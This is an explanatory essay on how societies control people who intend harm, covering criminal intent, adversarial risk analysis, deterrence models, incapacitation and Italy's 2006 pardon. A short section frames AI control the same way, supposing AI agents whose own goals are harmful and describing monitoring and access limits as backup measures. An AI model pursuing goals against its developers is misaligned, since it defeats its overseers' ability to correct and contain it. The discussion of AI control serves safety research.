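# Controlling people who intend to harm others, and what it suggests about controlling AI

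## What it means to control someone who intends harm

Some people set out to injure or kill others, and every society has methods for stopping them. Courts threaten punishment and prisons hold offenders. Police and psychologists try to work out who will be dangerous, governments restrict weapons and guard likely targets, and some programmes aim to change what offenders want. Controlling a person, in this sense, means acting against his will to make a harmful outcome less likely or less severe. Researchers in criminology, law and security studies examine how far this is possible. In recent years, artificial intelligence researchers have taken up the question too, because some of them expect to face systems whose own goals are harmful.

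### Intent, carelessness and impulse

Criminal lawyers have had to define exactly what it means to intend harm, because guilt and punishment often depend on it. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have drawn on for their own statutes, distinguishes four culpable states of mind. A person acts purposely when the result is his "conscious object". He acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. The Code does not count a convulsion or a movement during sleep as a voluntary act.

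A person intends harm when another person's injury or death is an aim of theirs. A builder who drops a beam from a roof and kills someone below may have aimed it at a foreman he hates. Or he may have wanted only to clear the roof, whether he knew that the pavement was packed, hoped that it was empty, or never thought to look. Only the builder who aimed at the foreman intended harm. The difference shows best when the beam misses, because he then looks for another beam, while the others have no reason to do anything more.

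Impulsive violence is harder to classify, since a man who pulls a knife in a quarrel may want to hurt someone at that moment but not have wanted to ten minutes earlier. In Vital City's *Before the Trigger Is Pulled*, the economist Jens Ludwig argues that most American shootings start as ordinary arguments and escalate when somebody has a gun. He cites an analysis of twenty years of FBI homicide records in which Miethe and colleagues classed 23 per cent of murders as instrumental (violence as a means to something else, such as a robbery) and 77 per cent as expressive (violence meant only to vent rage and hurt the other person). The figure supports him less than it seems to, because the expressive category is defined by motive and so includes planned killings, such as that of a husband who spends a month planning his wife's death out of hatred, as well as impulsive ones.

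Ludwig's other evidence comes from Stockholm, where the economist Michael Priks studied underground stations that received surveillance cameras on different dates. Property crime fell in those stations but violent crime did not, as one would expect if people in a fury ignore cameras that thieves notice. But Ludwig points out that people usually decide to carry a gun in a calm moment, hours before any quarrel, so even an impulsive killing may follow a deliberate decision that is easier to prevent.

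### An opponent who adapts

Deliberate harm is harder to prevent than accidental or impulsive harm because the person who intends it adapts to the measures against him. A locked cabinet may be enough to keep someone from getting a weapon during a rage that lasts ten minutes. Someone with a settled aim can look for the key, buy a different weapon or wait until the owner forgets to lock up.

Engineers and risk analysts were slow to account for intelligent adversaries. Most conventional risk assessment leaves them out, and analysts extended their tools only after the attacks of September 2001 pushed them to, according to the *Terrorism Cyber Security Workshop Report* (2018) from IRGC, a body that studies the governance of risk. NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes security from safety on the same ground. Safety engineers must allow for a changing environment, whereas security "faces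 an ever evolving adversary".

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, used deliberately simple cases to show that this difference can make a risk calculation useless. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and that the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because he expects defences there, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He picks the middle one, so the attacks that the experts thought most likely have no chance of happening. Now suppose instead that he has no idea which attack would work and attempts the one that the experts rate most likely to succeed. Their prediction comes true, but a random ranking would have come true as well, because he would have followed that too. An attacker who waits until his chance of success is very high will also succeed more often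 per attempt than a hasty one, so nobody can state how often attacks succeed without knowing how long the attackers are prepared to wait.

Brown and Cox also give a numerical example in which the defender does better by hedging against what the attacker may learn. The attacker has two plans, A with a 30 per cent chance of success and B with a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker knows only the odds, B is his obvious choice, and the obvious defence is to protect heavily against B. But if he can find out beforehand whether B will work, then four times in ten he will learn that it won't and turn to A. Protecting against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting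 the defence saves 576,000.

However, the same capacity to learn and choose can also help the defender. In the example, an attacker who can test both plans in advance finds 28 per cent of the time that neither would work, and so does not attack. A person who weighs his chances may be discouraged, so deterrence has a place in security that it does not have in the analysis of earthquakes or of dams and reactors failing by themselves.

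### Guarantee and reduction

People use "control" in two senses, and whether it is possible to control someone who intends harm depends on which one they mean. Full control guarantees that the harm does not happen. Control in the weaker sense makes the harm less likely or less severe. A single murder refutes a claim to have guaranteed safety, but it is little evidence against a claim to have reduced risk, which one can test only by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A country with a murder every week can therefore still have effective control of violence in the weaker sense.

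Police Human Rights Resources' *Osman v. The United Kingdom* reproduces the main paragraphs of a 1998 European Court of Human Rights judgment on a shooting that the police had failed to prevent. The judges held that the authorities breach their duty to protect life if they knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person and did not take the steps reasonably expected of them. The judges refused to impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden", partly because human conduct is unpredictable. They added that the police must respect due process while preventing crime.

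A later case tested that standard. According to *Kurt v Austria*, LSE's summary of the proceedings, Austrian police barred a violent husband from the family home in May 2012. Three days later he went to his children's school, asked to see them in private and shot his son, who died within days. The mother argued that the authorities should have detained him. In 2021 the court's Grand Chamber ruled against her, describing the duty to take preventive measures as "an obligation of means, not of result".

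The order covered certain addresses and left him free to go anywhere else in town. We can only guess whether that led him to the school. In the judgment, reproduced on the legal site lagen.nu, the mother complained that the law at the time did not allow the order to be extended to the school. The government replied that all his known violence had been at home and that nobody could have foreseen an attack elsewhere. Austria later changed its law, first to let orders cover schools and day-care centres, and then to keep the offender 100 metres away from the protected person, wherever that person is.

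The judges were divided over whether the authorities had done what they could. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria* argues that a better risk assessment and a warning to the school would have prevented the killing. This criticism seems fair. It concerns control in the weaker sense, since it is about how much risk the police could have removed with powers they already had or could easily have used.

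The state can't guarantee that it will prevent harm in these cases, for two reasons. The first is that it may not know who is dangerous, and this man had appeared calm and cooperative to the police. The second is that it restrains itself. A government willing to imprison everyone who had ever made a threat would have stopped this father, but it would also have imprisoned a great many people who would never have hurt anyone. Even that government would face the question, which occupied Hobbes and Kant, of whether force alone can keep order among people with no good will.

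Some theorists doubt that control exists even in the weaker sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such view. Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, and they recommend that would-be controllers observe how the system works and shape its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that doing so is very close to what they mean by control, which is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They treat control as a matter of degree. By their definition, a police force that aims to halve the number of killings may well be in control, but one that aims to prevent all killings probably can't reliably achieve its goal.

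### Counting expected harm

Since reductions come in amounts, it helps to have some way of adding them up. A simple one multiplies four numbers:

*expected harm = people with the intent × share who try × share who succeed × harm per success*

Suppose that 1,000 people would like to kill, that 10 per cent of them try, that 20 per cent of those who try succeed, and that each success kills five people. Then 100 people make an attempt, 20 succeed and 100 victims die. Halving one of these four factors leaves 50 victims, halving two leaves 25 and halving three leaves 12.5, so three measures that are each only half effective together remove seven-eighths of the harm. Guaranteeing no victims would require at least one factor to be exactly zero, which repeated halving never achieves. The calculation also assumes that each person tries only once, so it understates the harm if people can keep trying.

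The usual methods of control act on different factors. Deterrence, which means persuading people not to act by threatening a penalty, lowers the share who try. Incapacitation also lowers that share by making a person physically unable to do harm, usually through imprisonment. A prisoner may still want to kill people but cannot reach them while he is inside. This lowers total harm only if he would otherwise have made an attempt. Situational prevention means changing places, objects and routines so that a harmful act is harder, riskier or less rewarding. It mainly lowers the share who succeed, though some people will see the difficulty and not try. Where it removes the deadliest weapons, it also lowers the harm per success. Ludwig makes this point in Vital City about London and Tokyo, where people also lose their tempers but seldom have a gun within reach. Persuasion and treatment, if they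 work, reduce the number of people who intend harm. Prediction changes none of the four factors by itself and is useful only for deciding where to apply the other methods.

Analysts of terrorism use nearly the same formula. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) define risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, times the consequences. They concede that the probability of an attack is the hardest part to estimate, since it depends on what is in other people's minds. In their example, American intelligence officers wrote in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When asked what odds he had meant, Sherman Kent of the Board of National Estimates said 65 to 35 in favour. He then polled the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their odds varied between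 80 to 20 in favour and 80 to 20 against. Ezell and colleagues take this as a reason to write probabilities as numbers. It is equally a reason to distrust a single number for intent when we don't know how many opinions went into it.

Brown and Cox's deeper objection is that the factors change as attackers respond to defences. In the example above, suppose that new guards halve the share of attackers who succeed, from 20 to 10 per cent, and planners therefore expect 50 victims instead of 100. If half of the attackers go to unguarded places and succeed there as often as before, there will be 75 victims. Ezell and colleagues accept that attackers adapt, and answer that analysts should reassess the probabilities after each new defence and show the revised figures beside the old ones. That is sensible, but they admit that it is nearly impossible to tell how much an attacker knows about a defence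 or has changed his plans because of it. Multiplying the factors is a good way to keep track of what each method is supposed to do, but the resulting forecast is only as good as the analyst's guess about how attackers will respond.

### Why AI researchers ask the question

AI safety research faces the same problem because developers may fail at alignment, which means giving an AI system goals and dispositions that its developers or society would endorse. The concern is greatest with AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes agents as a major focus of development. An AI system can do harm because a malicious person uses it that way, or because its own goals are harmful, whatever its users want. *An Approach to Technical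 AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out different defences for each danger. Against misuse, developers try to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. Against harmful goals, they first try to train an aligned model, then add monitoring and limits on access that should reduce the damage if the training has failed. These backup measures are control in the same sense that applies to people, and they don't depend on settling whether a machine has a mind. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as setting goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. Malicious users would remain a danger even if alignment succeeded. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

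## Deterring people by the threat of punishment

A threat that deters a crime saves the expense of investigating it and imprisoning the offender. The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that it is better to prevent crimes than to punish them, and Jeremy Bentham took up the idea in England. Both thought that people tempted by a crime weigh what they might gain against what they might suffer. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin sets out the three properties of punishment that theorists have relied on since Beccaria and Bentham. Certainty is the probability that a legal penalty follows the crime, severity is how harsh the penalty is, and immediacy is how soon it comes. Most modern theorists give immediacy little attention. It is hard to measure, and its effect is unclear even in theory, since someone who has to go to prison may prefer to get it over with.

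### A model of the choice

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker turned this reasoning into a formal model. In the simple version given by Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, a person commits a crime if

*(1 − p) × U(success) + p × U(caught) > U(refrain)*

Here *p* is the probability that the authorities catch and punish him, and *U* is the value he puts on each outcome. The model applies to anyone, sensible or not, who compares the options and takes the one he likes best, whether he wants money, revenge or a massacre.

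Suppose that getting away with the crime is worth 10 to him, being caught is worth −40 and staying at home is worth 0. The left side comes to 10 − 50*p*, which is positive only while *p* is below 20 per cent. He offends if he thinks his chance of being caught is lower than that, and refrains if he thinks it is higher. In general, the threshold is

*p\* = [U(success) − U(refrain)] ÷ [U(success) − U(caught)]*

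The state can therefore deter him by raising the chance of capture above the threshold or by lowering the threshold. A penalty that he values at −90 instead of −40 lowers it from 20 to 10 per cent. A job or a family that makes staying out of trouble worth 5 instead of 0 has the same effect. If letting an insult pass would make him lose face, so that refraining is worth −5, the threshold rises to 30 per cent. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory*, complain that Beccaria and Bentham concentrated on what people gain and lose by committing crimes and missed what they gain and lose by obeying the law. They also draw on work on defiance, according to which punishment that people regard as illegitimate gives them a new motive to offend.

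Becker concluded that the best policy combines a fairly low chance of punishment with long sentences. A 20 per cent chance of five years in prison and a 10 per cent chance of ten years both average one year per crime. But if a person dreads the later years of a sentence more than the early ones, the second threat deters him more. As Durlauf and Nagin explain, the state can then spend less on police and also has fewer crimes to punish. The logic is sound, but most of the evidence collected since 1968 suggests that real offenders don't respond to long sentences in this way.

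### Why the chance of being caught matters more

Nagin reads the research as showing that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity, and that the certainty of being caught is specifically what matters. One reason is that much of the harm to the offender comes from the arrest itself. Family and friends disapprove and the offender may lose their job, largely regardless of the sentence.

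In the model, this can determine whether a harsher sentence deters someone. The same man loses 40 if the police catch him, and he offends when the chance of capture is 12 per cent. If the whole loss comes from the sentence, doubling the pain of the sentence raises his loss to 80 and deters him. But if 25 of the 40 comes from the arrest and only 15 from the sentence, doubling the pain of the sentence raises his loss only to 55, and he still offends. Doubling the chance of capture to 24 per cent deters him in both cases.

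People may also discount the future, so that the tenth year of a sentence hardly affects their decision, and they may not know what the sentence is. According to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), an official American summary of an earlier review by Nagin, harsher laws do little to deter crime partly because offenders don't know the penalties for particular crimes. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) also concentrates on what people believe about the risk, since a risk they haven't noticed can't deter them. It ranks the certainty of punishment first, then its speed, then its severity.

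"Certainty" covers several steps. The police have to identify the offender, a court has to convict him, and a judge has to choose prison over a lighter penalty. NIJ finds no evidence that deterrence grows when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely, which leaves identification as the step that matters. It is also the step at which most offenders escape. In Italy in 2006, the police found the offender for only about 22 per cent of reported crimes. The man in the first example, whose threshold is 20 per cent, would only just have refrained at those odds. But the figure is an average over all reported crimes, and police usually work much harder on a murder.

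This evidence doesn't show that capture deters if no punishment follows it. Nagin describes a randomised trial in which Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski tested ways of getting people to pay court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay, and the researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". The penalty was modest, but anyone who kept refusing to pay was very likely to get it.

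### What longer sentences achieve

It is hard to measure whether longer sentences deter crime. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s compared American states and found less crime where a larger share of crimes led to prison. But high crime may itself reduce the share of offenders punished, by overstretching the courts. Durlauf and Nagin point out a second, arithmetical flaw. If one state records its crimes more thoroughly than another, its recorded crime rate goes up and its number of prisoners per recorded crime goes down, so punishment looks effective even if it has no effect. Later researchers followed prison populations over time, but a large prison population can reduce crime by keeping offenders off the street, even if it deters no one.

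Better studies compare people who face different penalties for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. Besides the trial on fines, Nagin finds four such studies convincing, and three of them detected no clear deterrent effect. Raphael and Ludwig examined Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, which sent people to federal court, where sentences were far longer, if they had a criminal record and used a gun. They found no effect when they compared adult homicide arrests with juvenile ones, and Richmond with cities that had similar earlier trends. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending in Florida at the age of 18, when people pass from juvenile courts to harsher adult ones. They found a tiny drop that could easily have been chance. Hjalmarsson found that when young men reached the adult age, their estimate of the chance of being jailed for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage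 points, but she found no convincing evidence that their behaviour changed.

In the remaining study, Helland and Tabarrok did find an effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third conviction for a serious or violent felony can bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two such convictions with people who had also been tried for a second such felony but were convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were alike in age, race and time spent in prison. Those one conviction away from the long sentence had about 20 per cent fewer later arrests. Even so, Helland and Tabarrok calculated that keeping someone in prison for 25 years probably costs far more than the prevented crimes would have.

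The best evidence that severity matters comes from Italy, where Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, followed 20,950 prisoners for seven months after a mass pardon in August 2006. The pardon suspended the rest of each person's sentence and added it to the penalty for any sufficiently serious new crime within five years. People with the same original sentence therefore faced different penalties for reoffending, depending mostly on when they had entered prison. On average, the probability of returning to prison during the seven months was 11.5 per cent, and each additional suspended month reduced it by 0.16 percentage points, or about 1.3 per cent. Among people with more suspended time than was typical for their original sentence, 10.2 per cent reoffended, against 12.9 per cent of those with less.

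A person threatened with an extra month in prison had also served one month less, so the 0.16 points reflect the combined effect of both. Assuming that the time served made no difference, Drago and colleagues estimate that raising expected sentences by a quarter would cut reoffending over seven months by about 18 per cent. The response was nearly the same among people whose earlier crimes were violent as among those who had committed property crimes, so threats can deter at least some violent offenders.

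This result is compatible with Nagin's conclusion, which is that each further year of a sentence adds less deterrence, not that length never matters. Going from no prison to a short stay may deter a good deal, while going from 20 years to 25 deters hardly anyone. The Italians' original sentences averaged a little over three years, and they faced an average of 14.5 extra months if they reoffended, so for most of them an extra month should still matter. For people whose original sentences exceeded 69 months, Drago and colleagues found only a very small response that they could not distinguish from zero. They infer that the more dangerous prisoners are not deterred. The estimate for this group is too imprecise to establish that, but it suggests that threats may not stop the worst offenders. The pardon also excluded people convicted of terrorism, mafia crimes or massacres, so the data don't show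 how they would have behaved.

The Italian threat was also unusually clear, because each person could know exactly how many months he would have to serve if he offended again. Most potential offenders have only a vague idea of the penalty. The Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing*, a 2024 review for England and Wales, found no robust evidence that more severe sentences deter more, but it raised the possibility that suspended sentences might have a special effect because of the threat of further punishment. The pardon, which amounted to a suspended sentence for some 20,000 people, suggests that they may have this effect.

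Reviewers still disagree about the size of the effect. In *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, part of a review of prison and crime for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2017) accepts that the prospect of prison must deter some people, but regards the effect as negligible. In *Prison And Crime* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander compared one review in favour of imprisonment, one against it and one by Nagin. He often could not decide which side was right about the statistics, and used Nagin's review as a tiebreaker. The evidence on the death penalty, the most severe threat, is even weaker. NIJ quotes the National Academy of Sciences as calling the research "uninformative" about whether executions raise, lower or have no effect on homicide rates.

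### Police patrols and warnings to gangs

If the risk of capture is what deters people, more police in the right places should reduce crime. *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (1995) reports a test of this in Minneapolis. Sherman and Weisburd chose 110 small, high-crime areas and randomly assigned 55 of them to receive extra patrols for a year. Those areas got about twice as much police presence as the other 55, and calls reporting crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent relative to the others.

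Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) summarises 65 later studies of this kind, including 27 randomised trials, and describes the reductions as small but meaningful. Crime in nearby streets was more likely to fall than to rise, which suggests that most offenders did not simply move there. But a drop in all reported crime is weak evidence that policing deters people determined to kill. The sight of a police officer may put off an opportunistic car thief, while somebody with a particular victim in mind can wait until the victim goes home.

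Focused deterrence programmes try to reach more dangerous people by speaking to them directly. Police and prosecutors identify the gangs behind a city's shootings, call in some of their members, and warn them that after the next killing they will turn their full attention to the whole group. Social workers offer help to anyone who wants to leave, and local people ask them to stop. In the model, the warning raises the perceived chance of capture and the offer of help raises the value of refraining. Threatening the whole group also gives its members a reason to restrain the angriest among them.

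*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) reviewed 50 evaluations of such programmes. Crime was 23 per cent lower on average in the groups that received the programme than in the comparison groups. It was only 16 per cent lower in the nine randomised experiments, which are the better guide because cities that volunteer for a programme may differ from those that do not. An earlier review, *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2021), covered only 24 evaluations, none of them randomised. The largest reductions came from programmes against gun violence by gangs and similar groups. *Psychosocial Interventions Preventing Gang Related Crime Among Young People* (2025), a review of 42 studies, also concludes that focused deterrence prevents gang violence, though it probably relies on some of the same evaluations.

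These results are encouraging, and they concern people who actually shoot each other. However, Braga and colleagues report that cities have trouble running the programmes as designed and keeping them going, and that nobody has yet worked out which part produces the results. If the help matters more than the warning, the programmes are only partly evidence for deterrence.

### People with nothing to lose

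For some people, capture is no worse than staying at home, contrary to what we have assumed so far. If a person values being caught at 0, the same as refraining, and still values success at 10, the expected value of an attempt is 10 × (1 − *p*), which is positive for every probability of capture *p* below 1. Someone who welcomes death or capture and values it at 5 goes ahead even if failure is certain. No sentence can deter him, because he has already accepted being punished.

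The threat of punishment can fail even if an attacker doesn't want to die. It deters him only if being caught or killed would be worse for him than going on with his life as it is. If going on is worth −20 to him and being shot by the police is worth −15, the threat of being shot gives him no reason to hold back. Other attackers want an audience, which a trial can provide. The man who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 surrendered to the police and used his trial to explain his politics, so the prospect of a trial is unlikely to have deterred him.

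Many mass attackers kill themselves. Blair and Schweit (2014), in *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States*, counted 160 incidents between 2000 and 2013 in which someone was killing or trying to kill people in a populated place. In 64 of them, or 40 per cent, the attacker killed himself. This is only a rough guide to how many attackers expected to die, because some may have decided on suicide when they heard the sirens, and others may have expected the police to shoot them but survived.

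The figure is also biased, because it counts only attackers whom the threat of punishment failed to stop and leaves out people who considered an attack but were deterred by fear of prison. We therefore cannot conclude that 40 per cent of all potential attackers are undeterrable, or that the other 60 per cent are deterrable. The count does show that a substantial number of people carry out attacks and then impose on themselves a penalty at least as heavy as any a court could have ordered.

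### Deterrence by denial

A state that cannot frighten such people with punishment may still be able to deter them by persuading them that they will fail, which is called deterrence by denial. Let *p* now be the chance that guards or locked doors stop the attack, and suppose that an attacker who is stopped loses only some wasted effort, worth −1. The expected value of trying is 10 − 11*p*, so he gives up only if *p* exceeds ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent. Few public places are defended that well. The man who feared a penalty of −40 gave up at 20 per cent.

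A defence can stop an attack even if it fails to deter the attacker, whereas a threat of punishment reduces crime only if it deters people. Guards who defeat half of all attempts can halve the number of successes even if they discourage nobody. However, an attacker who loses little by failing may try again. If he has an 80 per cent chance of being stopped, he still finds each attempt worthwhile, and on average he needs five attempts to succeed.

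That is why it helps to arrest the people whom a defence stops. If the police catch half of them, and arrest is worth −40 to each, the average loss from being stopped rises from 1 to 20.5 and the threshold drops from 91 to about 33 per cent. The threat of arrest won't deter someone who does not mind prison, but he may care a great deal about success, especially if he plans to die in the attack and so can try only once. If a pointless death is worth −30 to him, he gives up when the chance of being stopped exceeds 25 per cent. Similarly, the attacker in Brown and Cox's example does not attack once he finds out that neither of his plans would work. A defence can discourage an attacker only if he knows about it, though a hidden one may still catch him.

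### Whether terrorists can be deterred

After September 2001, many officials and scholars believed that terrorists could not be deterred. In *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva divide the case for that view into three claims: that terrorists are irrational, that they value their cause far above anything a state could take from them, and that they are impossible to find, so no state can carry out its threat. They reject all three. On the first claim, a person can have fanatical aims and still choose carefully how to pursue them, which is all the choice model requires.

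In reply to the claim about values, they argue that a terrorist organisation contains many people besides those who die in its attacks. Planners, funders, recruiters, smugglers and friendly officials have money, families and careers. The organisation also has political goals, which a state can put at risk. Their main example is the southern Philippines, where a separatist movement stood to lose its chance of self-government if it worked with al-Qaida's allies. Such pressure may work on a group that wants territory, but a state has much less to bargain over with one that wants only to destroy its enemies.

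A weak threat against each of several helpers can prevent most attacks that need them all, even if no threat affects the bomber himself. Suppose an attack needs five helpers who cannot be replaced at short notice, and the threat of prison or lost assets has a 20 per cent chance of deterring each one. All five will then go through with it only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). This result depends on the helpers being scarce and deciding independently. A rich organisation can find another smuggler, and a man who attacks alone with a legally bought gun needs no helpers.

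Matthew Kroenig and Barry Pavel, in *How to Deter Terrorism* (2012), put more weight on denial. They argue that even terrorists who are willing to die don't want to fail, so governments can deter particular attacks by making success unlikely. An often-cited example is Iyman Faris, an Ohio lorry driver who scouted the Brooklyn Bridge for al-Qaida. In early 2003 he told his superiors that "the weather is too hot". According to American prosecutors, he meant that the plot was unlikely to succeed because of the bridge's security.

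Such cases are hard to interpret because successful deterrence leaves no evidence unless somebody confesses, and a plotter who has lost his nerve may blame the guards. In the bridge case, the defence seems to have protected the bridge, but al-Qaida still aimed to kill Americans. The sceptics and their critics are therefore closer than they appear. The sceptics are probably right that no threat will make the most committed people give up violence, but threats and defences can probably still deprive those people of some of the help they need and some of the targets they would have chosen, as the critics argue.

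### When a threat changes the method

The threat of punishment can change how people offend without stopping them, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence. The sociologist Jack Gibbs introduced the term in the 1970s to describe offenders cutting back to reduce their risk of punishment, and later writers extended it to changes in method. A drug dealer may sell only to people he knows, or carry so little that a search would lead only to a minor charge.

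The choice model can account for this if the offender has more than two options. Suppose that a bold way of committing a crime is worth 10 to him if he escapes and carries a 25 per cent chance of capture, while a cautious way is worth 7 if he escapes and carries a 10 per cent chance. Capture is worth −40 either way. The bold crime has an expected value of −2.5, so the threat deters him from it. But the cautious one has an expected value of 2.3, so he commits that instead. Society gains if the cautious crime does less harm, but it may be harder to detect or worse for the victim.

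Beccaria warned that if the law punishes a lesser and a greater crime equally, nothing discourages people from committing the greater one. For example, a robber might value the money he steals at 20 and lose it if he is caught. He has a 30 per cent chance of capture if he leaves the only witness alive and a 20 per cent chance if he kills her. If the penalty is 10 for robbery and 40 for murder, sparing her is worth 11 to him and killing her is worth 8, so he spares her. If a new law raises the penalty for robbery to 40 as well, sparing her is worth only 2 and killing her is still worth 8, so he still has reason to commit the robbery and now has reason to kill her too.

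Between 1993 and 1995, 24 US states passed three-strikes laws. In *Lethal effects of three strikes*, Marvell and Moody (2001) compared states over many years and found that the laws were associated with 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 per cent more in the long run. They found little sign that the laws reduced other crime. They argue that the likely reason for the extra homicides is that a few criminals who feared the longer sentences killed victims and witnesses to avoid resistance or identification. Criminals facing such sentences do have this incentive, but Marvell and Moody inferred the motive from state totals and did not observe it in particular killings. An increase of a quarter in all homicides also seems too large for a few criminals to have caused, so something else that changed in those states may account for part of it.

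Restrictive deterrence also makes the more favourable studies harder to interpret. Helland and Tabarrok measured arrests, and Drago and colleagues counted people who returned to prison after a new charge. Both figures fall if people commit fewer crimes, but also if they commit just as many and take more care not to be caught. The Italian results appeared within seven months and across very different kinds of offender, so greater caution probably doesn't explain all of them. Caution could matter a good deal among the most dangerous people, because someone who is determined to kill but fears prison may respond to the threat by planning better.

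## Holding people where they cannot do harm

Incapacitation can stop even people whom threats don't deter. How much harm it prevents depends on what the prisoner would have done if free, what other people do in his absence, and what he does after release.

### What a year in prison prevents

The gain from holding someone is his rate of offending, less three deductions:

*harm averted per year held = offending rate − replacement − harm done in or from prison − later rise in offending*

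Replacement means that another person takes over the crimes of someone the state has detained. The last term spreads any extra crimes after release over the years served. Suppose a burglar who would commit 12 burglaries a year serves two years in prison. While he is away, a rival takes over three of his burglaries each year. He also assaults other prisoners, which we might count as equal to one burglary a year. For four years after his release, he commits one more burglary a year than he would have without prison, which adds two for each year served. Each year in prison then averts harm equal to six burglaries (12 − 3 − 1 − 2), half the number he would have committed if free.

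Whether someone replaces an imprisoned offender depends on why the crime happens. When the police arrest a drug dealer, his customers still want drugs and somebody else can make money by selling to them. When they arrest a husband who wants to kill his wife, nobody takes his place. A gang's gunman is somewhere in between, because some of his shootings are personal and others are jobs the gang can recruit someone else to do. Incapacitation should therefore work better against private hatred than against organisations. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (2025) estimates that imprisonment averts only 9 per cent of "cartel potential", and finds that members reoffend at a high rate. The records behind such estimates are limited, because courts usually convict cartel members of a particular murder or kidnapping and seldom of organised crime.

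Even dangerous people rarely commit very serious crimes. If each of 20 men would kill once in 20 years, holding all of them for a year prevents one death on average. Whether that is worth doing depends on how well the state can identify those 20 men.

### The Italian pardon of 2006

The pardon that Drago and colleagues used to study deterrence also shows what happens when a country suddenly stops holding a third of its prisoners. Italian prisons were at about 130 per cent of capacity when parliament passed the law on 31 July 2006. It took three years off every eligible prisoner's sentence from the next day, so most of those with less than three years left to serve went free almost at once, without supervision. The prison population fell by 21,863, or 36 per cent, and the number of prisoners per 100,000 Italians dropped from 103 to 66.

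To measure the effect on crime, Buonanno and Raphael (2013), in *Incarceration and Incapacitation*, started from a simple model. If prisoners commit no crimes and each of them would commit *c* crimes a month outside, then

*c = rise in monthly crimes ÷ fall in the number of prisoners*

Their most complete version adjusts for the season, the year and the trend before the pardon. It estimates that reported crime rose by 57 a month per 100,000 people, while the prison population fell by 38 per 100,000. That is 1.5 crimes a month for each person released, or about 18 a year. Their other versions gave lower estimates, down to 14 a year. The result is unusually convincing because the release was abrupt, and few other causes of crime change by a third from one month to the next.

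The range of 14 to 18 probably understates how many crimes prison had been preventing, because the threat of having to serve the rest of their old sentences deterred some of the released prisoners from offending. Buonanno and Raphael calculated from Drago and colleagues' results that this threat had cut offending by 16 per cent. Adjusting for it raises the estimate to between 17 and 21 crimes prevented per prison year.

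The prisons then refilled, reaching 98 prisoners per 100,000 people by December 2008, and crime fell as they filled. Comparing the two trends gives a higher estimate, of 22 to 46 crimes per prison year. Most of the people filling the cells were new. By the end of 2007, only 5,529 of the 27,010 people pardoned so far had returned to prison. The released prisoners were nearly 39 on average and had already served about two years. Because people commit fewer crimes as they get older, Buonanno and Raphael think the new prisoners were more active criminals than those released. The most active of those pardoned were also probably the first to return.

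Since these estimates use all reported crime, they already partly account for replacement. If a returning thief pushes out another who had taken over his territory, total thefts rise by less than the number he commits. But if the other thief takes longer than a month or two to give up, the sudden jump in crime overstates the lasting effect of the release.

Theft made up 70 to 90 per cent of the extra crime. In the most complete version of the analysis, each year a person spent in prison prevented about 13 thefts and 0.6 robberies. The national figures showed no clear rise in other violence, but a comparison of Italy's 103 provinces suggested that each released prisoner added about half a violent crime a year. Kidnapping and sexual assault did not clearly rise in either comparison, and neither had a separate category for homicide.

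That is not evidence that prison does little to prevent grave violence, because the law excluded kidnappers and serious sex offenders as well as terrorists and mafia members. The prisoners most intent on harming others therefore mostly stayed in prison. The pardon shows that imprisonment prevents a lot of ordinary crime, but it provides the least evidence about these prisoners, who are our main concern.

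### Why each extra prisoner prevents less

Evidence from older pardons is similar. In *The Incapacitation Effect of Incarceration*, Barbarino and Mastrobuoni (2014) studied eight that Italy passed between 1962 and 1990. They estimate that cutting the number of prisoners by 10 per cent raises total crime by 1.7 to 3 per cent through the loss of incapacitation alone. They could separate this from deterrence because the pardons were national but released many more people in some regions than in others. Any change in the punishment criminals expected would have applied throughout the country, so regional differences in how crime changed should come mainly from the released prisoners.

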